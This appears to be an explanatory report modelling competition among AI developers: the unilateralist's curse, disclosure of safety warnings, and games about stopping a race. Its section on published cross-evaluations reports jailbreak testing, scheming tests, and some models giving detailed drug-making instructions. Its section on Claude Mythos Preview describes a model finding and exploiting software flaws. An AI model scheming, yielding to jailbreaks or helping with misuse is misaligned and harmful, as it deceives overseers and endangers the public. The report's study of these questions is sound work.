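Developers can also misjudge danger without anyone lying. Several companies may honestly assess the same risk, reach different answers and keep those answers private. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can lead to harmful decisions even if every party cares only about the common good, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. If any one party can take a step that affects them all, the step happens as soon as one of them favours it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

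### One mistake is enough

Suppose five developers each have a similar system that is unsafe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its system is 41%. With two developers the risk is 19%, and with ten it is 65%. For n developers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

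The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many others could have imported rabbits but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

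In the race models, developers cut safety because they want to beat their rivals. The unilateralist's curse can arise even when developers are not hostile to one another and there is no prize for winning, so reducing hostility would not remove it. Both problems could occur together in a real race, because a company that gains from going ahead may also find it easier to believe that its system is safe.

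### When developers share the same mistakes

AI developers build similar systems and test them in similar ways, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all five developers rely on the same assessment half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance of an unsafe release is 10% when they share an assessment and 41% when they judge independently, or about 25% overall.

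This means that developers' mistakes tend to coincide, not that any single developer is more accurate, so their agreement is less reassuring. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a society in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers and all disagree with him. The minority then represents several opinions against the majority's one.

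### Ways of deciding and what they reveal

The table compares five rules for the five developers, again assuming independent errors. It assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system unsafe.

| Rule | Unsafe system released | Safe system held back |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 41% | almost never |
| Each allows for the curse | 23% | 5% |
| One named developer decides | 10% | 10% |
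| Majority vote | 1% | 1% |
| All must agree | almost never | 41% |

The second row uses a calculation from the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*. A developer's decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead. If the others would all act on a favourable assessment, their holding back means that all four saw danger, and a sensible developer should doubt its own result. But if every developer reasons this way and holds back, their silence no longer says anything about what they found. The developers reach an equilibrium when each goes ahead about half the time after a favourable assessment. (This assumes that safe and unsafe systems are equally common and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If an unsafe release is much worse, developers should go ahead less often.)

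Developers can follow this rule without telling each other anything about their systems. But they need to know how many rivals could act and how reliable those rivals' judgements are, and a secret project would make their calculation wrong. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason so carefully.

They also describe simpler rules, without claiming that any one method is best in every situation. A group can let one member decide, follow an existing law, or hold a vote. In a vote, each developer reveals only a yes or no, though taking part may show rivals that it can build the system. If a vote is impossible, a developer can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks most of the others would approve. It then has to guess their estimates, and people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

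The best-known case of scientists deferring to a group began in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when they met for a conference at Asilomar, California, and settled on guidelines for resuming the work.

Shared mistakes also make voting less reliable. If all five developers rely on the same assessment half the time, they will release an unsafe system by majority vote about 5% of the time instead of 1%. They could do better by pooling their evidence and judging it together, but this requires them to share the most information.

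### Sharing conclusions or sharing evidence

Suppose two developers each report a 10% chance that a planned system would cause a disaster. If both took the figure from the same public test, their combined estimate should still be 10%. But if each started at 50% and ran an independent test that moved the odds of safety to nine to one, the two tests together move the odds to 81 to one, and the risk falls to about 1.2%. The developers report the same figures in both cases, so they can't combine them correctly without knowing how each figure was reached.

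Averaging conclusions can also hide a warning. If one developer has found a definite failure that the other's test missed, both should accept the finding instead of averaging their estimates.

Competitors have reasons to distort the conclusions they share. A developer benefits if customers and regulators think its system is safe, and if rivals think their own systems are dangerous and slow down. Rivals cannot verify an unsupported estimate, so they may ignore even an honest warning. Test results that others can repeat are harder to distort, though a developer can still choose which ones to show. Sharing evidence of danger may also reveal how far the developer's technology has advanced.

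Pooling estimates corrects firms' mistakes about the danger but does not remove their reasons to take the risk, so they might race even if they agreed completely about how dangerous it was. The working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a model in which firms race once the market is large enough, even though success has a negative expected value for them.

### What a rival's delay might mean

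Developers that keep their estimates of the danger private still reveal something about them through their behavior. A rival that delays a launch may have found a danger, run into technical trouble or simply be careful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has found a serious problem, in which case it always delays. If the company is cautious and also delays half of its launches when it has found no serious problem, a delay raises the chance of a serious problem to 33%. If it is hasty and delays only a tenth of those launches, the chance rises to 71%. A delay by a hasty company is therefore a stronger warning. But a competitor that interprets the delay as weakness may speed up.

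Drug companies seem to learn from rivals abandoning projects. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival dropped one using similar technology, even though they then had one fewer competitor.

Bobtcheff and colleagues model firms competing to be first to invest in a project that may be worthless. Each firm runs its own tests, which can show conclusively that it is. If firms keep these bad results private, a firm whose rivals have not invested has to wonder whether one of them has already found the flaw, so it waits for more of its own results.

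In this model, if firms disclose every failure, each can treat the other's silence as evidence that the project is good. Two firms that see each other's failures need only half as long to reach a given level of confidence as a firm that sees only its own. But if the first to invest takes everything, competition pushes them to use the time saved to invest earlier, so a project that goes ahead is as likely to be bad as it would be without disclosure.

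When the loser also gets something, encouraging disclosure helps up to a point and then does harm. The best results come when one firm discloses and the other does not, so a rule that makes everyone disclose can make results worse. In this model, however, a failed investment harms only the investor. AI developers would have more reason to want rivals warned, since a rival's disaster would harm them too.

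### What a rival's safe release might mean

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or test it privately and decide later. A private test may miss a danger but never raises a false alarm. Releasing a system shows for certain whether it is safe and, because the two systems are similar, also gives the other firm information about the safety of its own.

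For example, suppose each of two rival firms' systems has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two systems' safety is 0.5, and a private test catches half of all dangers. A firm whose own test finds nothing lowers its estimate that its system is unsafe to 11%. That estimate falls to 5% if its rival has already released a system safely, but rises to 43% if the rival's system proved unsafe, even though the firm's own test was clean.

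A firm could use this information by waiting for its rival to go first. But waiting has a price, because the first to release keeps more of the market. Suppose that private tests are now perfect, the whole market is worth 1 in each period, and the first mover keeps 80% of it. A firm that supplies the whole market with an unsafe system pays 5 in liability, and two firms that share the market split both the profits and the costs. The formulas give these average profits, with firm A's first:

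| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.22, 0.46 |
| A releases now | 0.46, 0.22 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both skip a test that would have caught every danger. The chance that at least one system is unsafe is 28%. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to skip the test when their systems are more similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm expects a strong competitor later and gains more from getting ahead of it.

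When tests are weak and the systems are very similar, the opposite can happen. Each firm may hold back and let the other find out whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the firms would earn more in total if they released early. But they also find that it is best for neither firm to release early if the harm to society is very large and the two periods matter about equally.

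The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and end the harm. This assumption fits a faulty product better than an irreversible disaster. Rivals also can't learn in this way from systems that a developer uses only internally.

### What developers have disclosed

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so the tests could measure the models themselves.

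The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

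Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned with its developer's intentions. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Each company thus published results that favoured its competitor in some respects, which is some evidence that neither crudely skewed the results in its own favour.

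OpenAI said the exercise had confirmed much of what its own tests showed and exposed its models to unfamiliar scenarios. A rival's tests can catch mistakes that a developer's own tests would repeat. But these tests came after the models' release, so they could not have prevented it, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. OpenAI also warned against precise comparisons. In one set of tests, for instance, it reused prompts written to exploit weaknesses in particular models, and other models might have different weaknesses.

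OpenAI did not try to estimate the likelihood of real-world harm. The results therefore show how the models behaved in difficult tests, but not how much the companies disagreed about the chance of a disaster.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a published risk estimate, and METR's reviews offer a second opinion on the same systems. Anthropic and METR both called the risk low in 2026, even though METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two organizations can therefore both call the risk low and still disagree about how close the danger is. Outsiders can't tell which developer is the most optimistic unless each gives a probability for the same event over the same period.

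### The case against deference

A group can err by being too cautious. In the table of decision rules, requiring all five developers to agree blocks a safe system 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic party decides. They compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

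Bostrom and colleagues also concede that deference might have done harm in the past. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and argues that people already face enough pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong.

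Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a different defence of acting alone. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials can catch the dangers. Society can tolerate optimists when later checks can prevent the harm. Armstrong thought future AI would lack such protection because it would be new and poorly regulated, with a small chance of extreme harm. Deference therefore matters less for an AI product that others can test and withdraw than for a system that could do irreversible damage before anyone else examines it.

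Whether deference is beneficial also depends on who belongs to the group. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas warn in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that deference can strengthen groups that are already powerful. Their example is a criminal cartel that would be less dangerous if its bosses found it harder to cooperate. AI companies that agreed to defer to one another could likewise use the arrangement to keep out new competitors.

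A vote among leading developers would also leave out people who chose not to build such systems because they thought them too dangerous, which would bias the result towards going ahead. Including outsiders would help correct this, but they could judge a system only if its developer showed them the evidence. Sometimes releasing the evidence is itself the dangerous step.

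## Claude Mythos Preview: a safety warning that also reveals progress

A developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous ability in its model also reveals its progress to rivals. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also showed competitors how far Anthropic had got.

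### What Anthropic disclosed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would be less careful with them.

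The company therefore did not release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks out of the flaws it found.

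The restrictions kept Mythos Preview from the public, but the launch partners with access included Google, which builds competing models, and Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when it was announced.

Anthropic also published test results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). One test repeated an earlier experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned those flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a separate test on open-source programs, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets. Neither of the two earlier models tested had taken complete control of any.

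Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. A competitor could therefore conclude that Anthropic's model was better at much more than hacking, and that its own models would probably gain the same ability as they improved. Anthropic also gave direct evidence of the first point by publishing a long report that described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests.

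Readers could not immediately check most of the claims about flaws. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match, which would show that the company had written it by April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

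The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview and found that it was better at hacking than earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Rivals therefore had good reason to believe the warning, since it did not rest on the developer's word alone.

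### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed Mythos two weeks later in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Ding quotes him as calling Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman evidently thought the warning also advertised Anthropic's technology, but his remark doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything in response.

On 5 February, two months before Anthropic's warning, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that let verified security workers use the company's models with fewer restrictions. On 14 April, a week after the warning, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model made to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presented the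 expansion as part of years of work and did not mention Mythos. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.5, later in April and a security version in limited preview on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

The timing suggests that Anthropic's warning may have changed OpenAI's schedule, but the public record does not show that it did. OpenAI probably began work on GPT-5.4-Cyber more than a week before announcing it, though it could have brought the announcement forward. Ding writes that to settle the question, researchers would have to compare OpenAI's actions with its existing plans, which are secret. They would also have to separate efforts to build more capable models from efforts to give defenders better tools. Even if the warning prompted the expansion in April, helping more defenders use an existing model is not the kind of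 response that makes a race more dangerous.

### A rumour about a mathematics problem

Better evidence of a developer responding to news of progress comes from an episode with no safety warning. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company responded by running its newest internal model on all the problems still open.

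About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

The rumour was wrong. Its subjects, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem about fluids without internal friction. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to propose announcing their results together. Like the Americans during the missile gap, OpenAI had responded to an exaggerated report of a competitor's progress, although nobody seems to have exaggerated on purpose.

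Accounts differ on what the rumour changed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the effort began on 1 September. But Buckmaster, whose account appears in Scientific American, says OpenAI already had a team on the problem. He alleges that after learning of the pair's work, OpenAI concentrated on the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says it gave every version to separate groups of agents, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. If Buckmaster is right, the rumour gave OpenAI a hint about technique as well as news of a competitor's progress.

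OpenAI might have tested the new model on these problems soon anyway, because it had been training the model since 28 August and the model's performance had just jumped. There is also no sign that the company took less care, since OpenAI says it kept the same safeguards as in its other evaluations. The episode shows how quickly a developer can redirect an enormous amount of computing when it hears that someone else may be ahead. Speeding up the training of a new model would take longer and cost more.

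### How a warning can make a rival speed up

In November 2026, Ding published a model of this problem, in which a rival has to guess a developer's progress from a safety warning. Developer A tests its system and privately learns whether the system is dangerous. A also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage. It can publish evidence of a danger it has found or stay silent, but it can't invent evidence.

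A does not state in its warning how advanced it is. But advanced projects are more likely to find dangers, so rival B can infer from the warning that A is more likely to be advanced. In Ding's numerical example, A finds a danger 20% of the time. A is advanced in 70% of the cases where it finds a danger and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't.

If there is a danger, the chance of a disaster is 10%. A public warning lets defenders take precautions, such as repairing software, which lowers the chance to 7%. But B may respond by speeding up its own research. This response, called pursuit, adds four percentage points. A warning therefore makes a disaster less likely only if the chance of pursuit is below 75%.

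If B speeds up, it gains 10 if A is advanced and nothing if A is not. Either way, it loses 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, because B would also suffer in a disaster. Before hearing anything, B thinks there is a 22% chance that A is advanced. It would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it keeps to its planned pace. After a warning, speeding up would give B a net gain of 4 if A is advanced and a net loss of 6 if A is not, so B speeds up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least 60%.

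### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

If A published every danger it found, B would put the chance that A is advanced at 70% and would always speed up. But A can anticipate this. B's pursuit lowers A's payoff by 3 if A is advanced, because A has a valuable lead to lose, and by only 1 if it is not. Preparing the evidence, for example by having outsiders check it and removing details that would help attackers, also lowers A's payoff, by anywhere from 0 to 12 depending on the case.

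Suppose A gets a return of 4 from issuing a warning. If B always responded with pursuit, an advanced A would issue a warning only when the evidence cost less than 1 to prepare, while a less advanced A would do so whenever it cost less than 3. Less advanced developers would then issue so many of the warnings that B would put the chance of an advanced A at only 44%, too low for pursuit to be worthwhile. If B never responded with pursuit, advanced and less advanced developers would issue warnings equally often, so B would put the chance of an advanced A back at 70% and would want to pursue.

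In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced A then issues a warning if the evidence costs less than about 2.2 to prepare, and a less advanced A does so if it costs less than about 3.4. At a cost of 3, a less advanced A publishes the evidence and an advanced A doesn't, even though both have found the same danger. Knowing this, B puts the chance that a warning comes from an advanced A at exactly 60%. At that probability, B gains nothing on average whether or not it speeds up.

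Real companies don't set their research schedules at random, but Ding shows that the main results also hold when rivals have different costs of speeding up and each makes a definite choice. The probability of pursuit then depends on how many rivals have low enough costs.

### Rewards for warnings

The return on a warning has two parts. One is A's own benefit from making a disaster less likely, which is worth only 0.75 in the example. The other is any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. A return of 4 therefore includes an outside reward of 3.25. The table shows what happens at returns of 4 and 7, and what happens at 4 if A can also tell defenders about the danger in confidence:

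| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers reported by advanced developers | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Dangers reported by less advanced developers | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced developer | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of pursuit after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of disaster (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

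The changes in the last row are small because they are averages over all projects, most of which never lead to a warning. Without any warnings, the average chance of a disaster is 3.6%.

Raising the return from 4 to 7 leads to more warnings, but B then speeds up after every one. Each warning lowers the danger by three percentage points but raises it by four, so the extra warnings do harm. In the example, the best return is about 2.5, which lowers the chance of disaster by 0.039 points. If the return is above 4.95, having no warnings would be safer.

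A government that paid for warnings could easily miss this. It would receive more warnings, all of them true, and about the same share would come from advanced developers. The damage would show up only in the research schedules of the companies that had read the warnings.

### Telling defenders in confidence

The confidential channel in Ding's example reaches fewer defenders, so a private report lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points instead of three. A's return falls from 4 to 3.75. An advanced developer that reports privately gives up 0.25 but avoids any risk of pursuit, which would lower its return by 3.

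If public warnings led to pursuit more than 8.3% of the time (0.25 divided by 3), every advanced developer would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, and B would have no reason to speed up after seeing one. So in equilibrium, the chance of pursuit is at most 8.3%.

About a third of the advanced developers that report anything use the private channel. But public warnings, which are now more common and seldom lead to pursuit, account for about 0.13 of the 0.159-point fall in risk, and private reports for only about 0.03. Allowing only private reports would lower the risk by less, 0.125 points, because fewer defenders would hear about each danger. Forcing A to publish every danger it found would raise the risk by 0.2 points, because B would know that no advanced developer was hiding and would always speed up.

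These figures assume that private reports never leak. Project Glasswing was partly confidential, since Anthropic reported unrepaired flaws privately to the software's maintainers. But it would have been very hard to keep the model's existence secret while more than 50 organisations used it, especially with Google among them. Private reporting gives an advanced developer much less protection if a rival expects to hear about the report anyway.

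### Why warnings without outside rewards make disaster less likely

If A gets no outside reward, its only reason to issue a warning is to make a disaster less likely. A would suffer in that disaster whether an unrepaired flaw or B's haste caused it. If A expected the danger from B's pursuit to outweigh the benefit of the precautions, it would be giving something up to make itself less safe. A will therefore issue a warning only if it expects the warning to lower the overall risk. Economists call this a revealed preference argument because it infers how much someone values an outcome from what they give up to get it.

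With no outside reward in the example, B speeds up after only 11% of warnings, and the chance of disaster falls by 0.020 points. The result holds even if B isn't cautious and ignores the extra loss of 3 when a danger is confirmed. In that case, B would always speed up at a return of 4, and warnings would raise the risk by about 0.027 points. With no outside reward, B would speed up after about 22% of warnings, and warnings would still lower the risk.

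The argument holds only if A has no other motive, and publicity is an outside reward. Altman's complaint therefore matters even if everything Anthropic reported was true. If the announcement helped Anthropic win customers or investors, its decision to publish no longer proves that it expected the overall effect to be safer. Anthropic also spent a good deal on the project, but offering free use of a new model can also win customers. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

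The argument also depends on A caring equally about both causes of disaster. A developer might publish a warning that protects its own customers even if the resulting race endangers everyone else. In the model, A also predicts B's response correctly, but a well-meaning developer that underestimated its rivals could still make a disaster more likely.

Even if all these conditions hold, most dangers may stay secret. In the example without outside rewards, developers report only about 4% of the dangers they find. They might even report none if B took any warning as proof that A was advanced and always responded with pursuit. Even a less advanced developer would then lose 1 from pursuit and gain at most 0.75 from the warning, so nobody would issue one. Ding argues that B should not hold this belief, because less advanced developers have more to gain from issuing a warning, but without any warnings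 B would never learn that it was wrong.

### When news of a lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes that B could still catch up, since a lead too large to overcome would discourage B. Research on patent races, in which the first firm to finish an invention gets exclusive rights to it, has found that news of a smaller lead can also discourage a rival.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. More effort brings breakthroughs sooner but costs more. If each firm can see the other's progress and neither minds waiting for the prize, the equations imply that a rival's first breakthrough leads a firm with none to cut its effort by about 30%, but leads a firm that already has one to raise its effort by about three quarters.

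Kocourek's model also lets firms prove that they have made a breakthrough without revealing how, for example by showing a working prototype. If research is difficult, a firm announces its first breakthrough at once, because its rival probably hasn't made one yet and will be discouraged for a long time. If research is easy, the firm keeps quiet, because its rival will soon catch up and would work harder if it knew the race was close. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would prefer that its rival announce first. In a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Kováč, firms may also reveal progress to discourage a rival.

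News of progress can also encourage a rival by showing that something is possible. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, studies a race towards a goal that may be unattainable. When one competitor completes the first stage, the other learns that it is behind, but also that the stage can be completed.

The less confident a developer was that a new method could work, the more a rival's success with it encourages the developer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the method can work, and that it would have a 50% chance of winning if the method did. Its overall chance of winning is 20%. If it learns that a rival has made the method work, its chance might rise to 25% even though it is now behind, so it has more reason to try. If it had been 90% sure that the method would work, the same news would lower its chance from 45% to 25%.

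Bimpikis and colleagues suggest that contest organisers sometimes delay news of progress to keep everyone working. Someone who wanted to slow an AI race would often want the same news to make competitors work less.

AI also differs from a patent race because it has no obvious finishing line. Bimpikis and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Hörner of a race that never ends, in which firms work hardest when they are far ahead or far behind. Those far behind do so to stop their rival from getting out of reach. A large lead in AI might therefore not discourage a company that can afford to keep going.

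When Anthropic published its warning, the competitors with the most reason to speed up were those already closest to building an equally dangerous model. Anthropic had said that similar abilities would spread soon, and The Decoder, reporting on the British tests, also wrote that comparable models were probably not far behind. OpenAI was already preparing stronger models, so it had little reason to give up. It also expected those models to be much better at hacking, so it probably didn't need Mythos to show that this was possible. The announcement gave little reason to hurry to a small developer without the computing power to train such a model.

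## Stopping a race when rivals cannot see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it might be good if AI advanced slightly more slowly than expected. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." On another panel, a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies would join it, and he answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that both men insisted they could not slow down alone. Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

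Transformer and the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on even if the other stops. Hassabis described a different situation, in which he would want to stop if the others did.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) distinguishes these situations by the size of the danger. If the danger is small compared with the profits from further progress, a company keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, the company wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Both would then gain from stopping together, but neither wants to go first. The remarks at Davos don't show which situation AI companies are in, because a company that intended to keep racing could say the same thing.

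### A race in which only the stop is hidden

In *Racing to Ruin*, developers choose when to stop, rather than how careful to be as in the one-shot race models. Two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm therefore knows exactly how advanced its rival is if the rival is still active, but in later versions of the model it cannot see whether the rival has stopped.

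A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The rate at which this happens, called the hazard and written λ, depends only on the technology level of the more advanced firm. Both firms know the hazard.

Once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have already built. Only advancing is risky, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology. If one firm stops alone, the danger continues and its rival's progress reduces its profits.

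### What happens when each firm sees the other stop

Suppose each firm learns immediately when the other stops. Take a firm whose rival has just stopped at the same level. Advancing a little further would raise its profits by some percentage but risk losing everything. The firm does best to stop once the probability of that loss is at least as large as the percentage gain.

Fudenberg and Koh call the level at which this happens τᴿ, the first t at which Dᵢ log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t). π is a firm's rate of profit, and the left-hand side is the proportional gain in π from a little more progress while the rival's technology stays at t.

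If both firms are still racing when they reach τᴿ, either can end the race by stopping. Its rival will see this and, now racing alone, will stop too. At best, a firm that continues would pull ahead while its rival stays where it is, and at τᴿ even that is not worth the risk. So neither firm goes past this point. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each can count on the others to see it stop and then stop themselves.

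This limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a market according to how advanced they are. Suppose the hazard after t years is 0.2e^(0.4t) a year. Progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 a year by improving its product, and at a rate of 0.5 by winning customers from an equally advanced rival. The hazard reaches 0.8, the sum of these gains, after about 3.5 years. By then, there is a 78% chance that a disaster has happened.

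If the two firms could commit to stopping at the same moment, they would ignore the customers they win from each other, since those gains cancel out. They would stop after one year, when the hazard reached 0.3, with a 22% chance of disaster. Without such a commitment, seeing each other stop still keeps them from racing forever, but no equilibrium ends before about 1.9 years, when the chance of disaster is 44%, and in one equilibrium both firms race for 3.5 years.

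### What happens when the news is slow

A developer may not learn for some time that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh call this delay the detection lag. In their model, the lag is random with an average of 1/ω, so a higher ω means that news tends to arrive sooner. The news is always true but doesn't include when the rival stopped. A developer that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news having arrived yet.

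The simplest version of the model has a constant hazard, λ, and profits of exp(αtᵢ − βtⱼ), where tᵢ is the firm's own level and tⱼ is its rival's. If λ is greater than α, the danger outweighs the gain from going on alone, so τᴿ is zero and the firms would stop at once if they could see each other. The paper's numerical example sets λ at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and the discount rate, r, at 0.1. If time is measured in years, a race with these values ends in disaster after one year on average.

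The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, in years of current profit, when the average lag is one year:

| Outcome for the firm | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10.00 |
| Both race until disaster (R) | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops, but its rival never does (S) | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| It stops first, and its rival stops on hearing the news (F) | S + ω(1/r − S)/(ω + r + λ + β) | 4.68 |
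| Its rival has stopped, and it stops on hearing the news (W) | (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − α)) | 6.88 |

(The paper also requires r to be greater than α − β, which is not true of its own example. The formulas still work, because the hazard is high enough to keep the value of racing finite.)

If news of a stop travels very slowly, stopping first is worth little more than 0.74, because disaster will probably happen before the rival finds out, while racing is worth 1.18. A firm that expects its rival to keep racing until it hears of a stop will therefore race too. Racing forever is then an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, although both firms would be far better off with 10 each.

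This happens when ω is below rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 in the example. The average lag would therefore have to exceed 15 years, even though disaster strikes after only one year on average. Even a small chance of being followed in time justifies stopping first, because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. Firms will tolerate longer lags if the technology is more dangerous, and only shorter ones if they are more impatient or gain more from progress.

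Slow news alone is therefore a weak obstacle in this example. It makes endless racing possible but not inevitable, because both firms can stop today if each is certain that the other will, however long confirmation takes.

### Why firms hold out even when the news is fast

If the average lag in the example is shorter than 15 years, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. But they may not stop promptly, because each does better by stopping second. With a one-year lag, the firm that stops first gets 4.68 and the one that waits for the news gets 6.88. Each may keep racing in the hope that the other will stop first, which economists call a war of attrition.

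Holding out for a rival to stop first is less rewarding when news of a stop arrives faster. With an average lag of one month, stopping second is worth 9.60 and stopping first 9.06, a difference of 0.54. Each month in which both keep racing reduces the value to each of them by about 0.6, so a competitor that held out for more than about a month would lose more than it could gain.

For a wider range of profits and hazards, Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the firms overshoot τᴿ on average by an amount of the same order as the average lag. Halving a short lag roughly halves the upper limit on the average overshoot. But this limit is loose. With the numbers above and an average lag of one week, it is about five months.

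### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it learned that it was alone. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. A firm not of this type is willing. Let p be the probability that a rival is willing, and let ℓ = p/(1 − p) be the odds.

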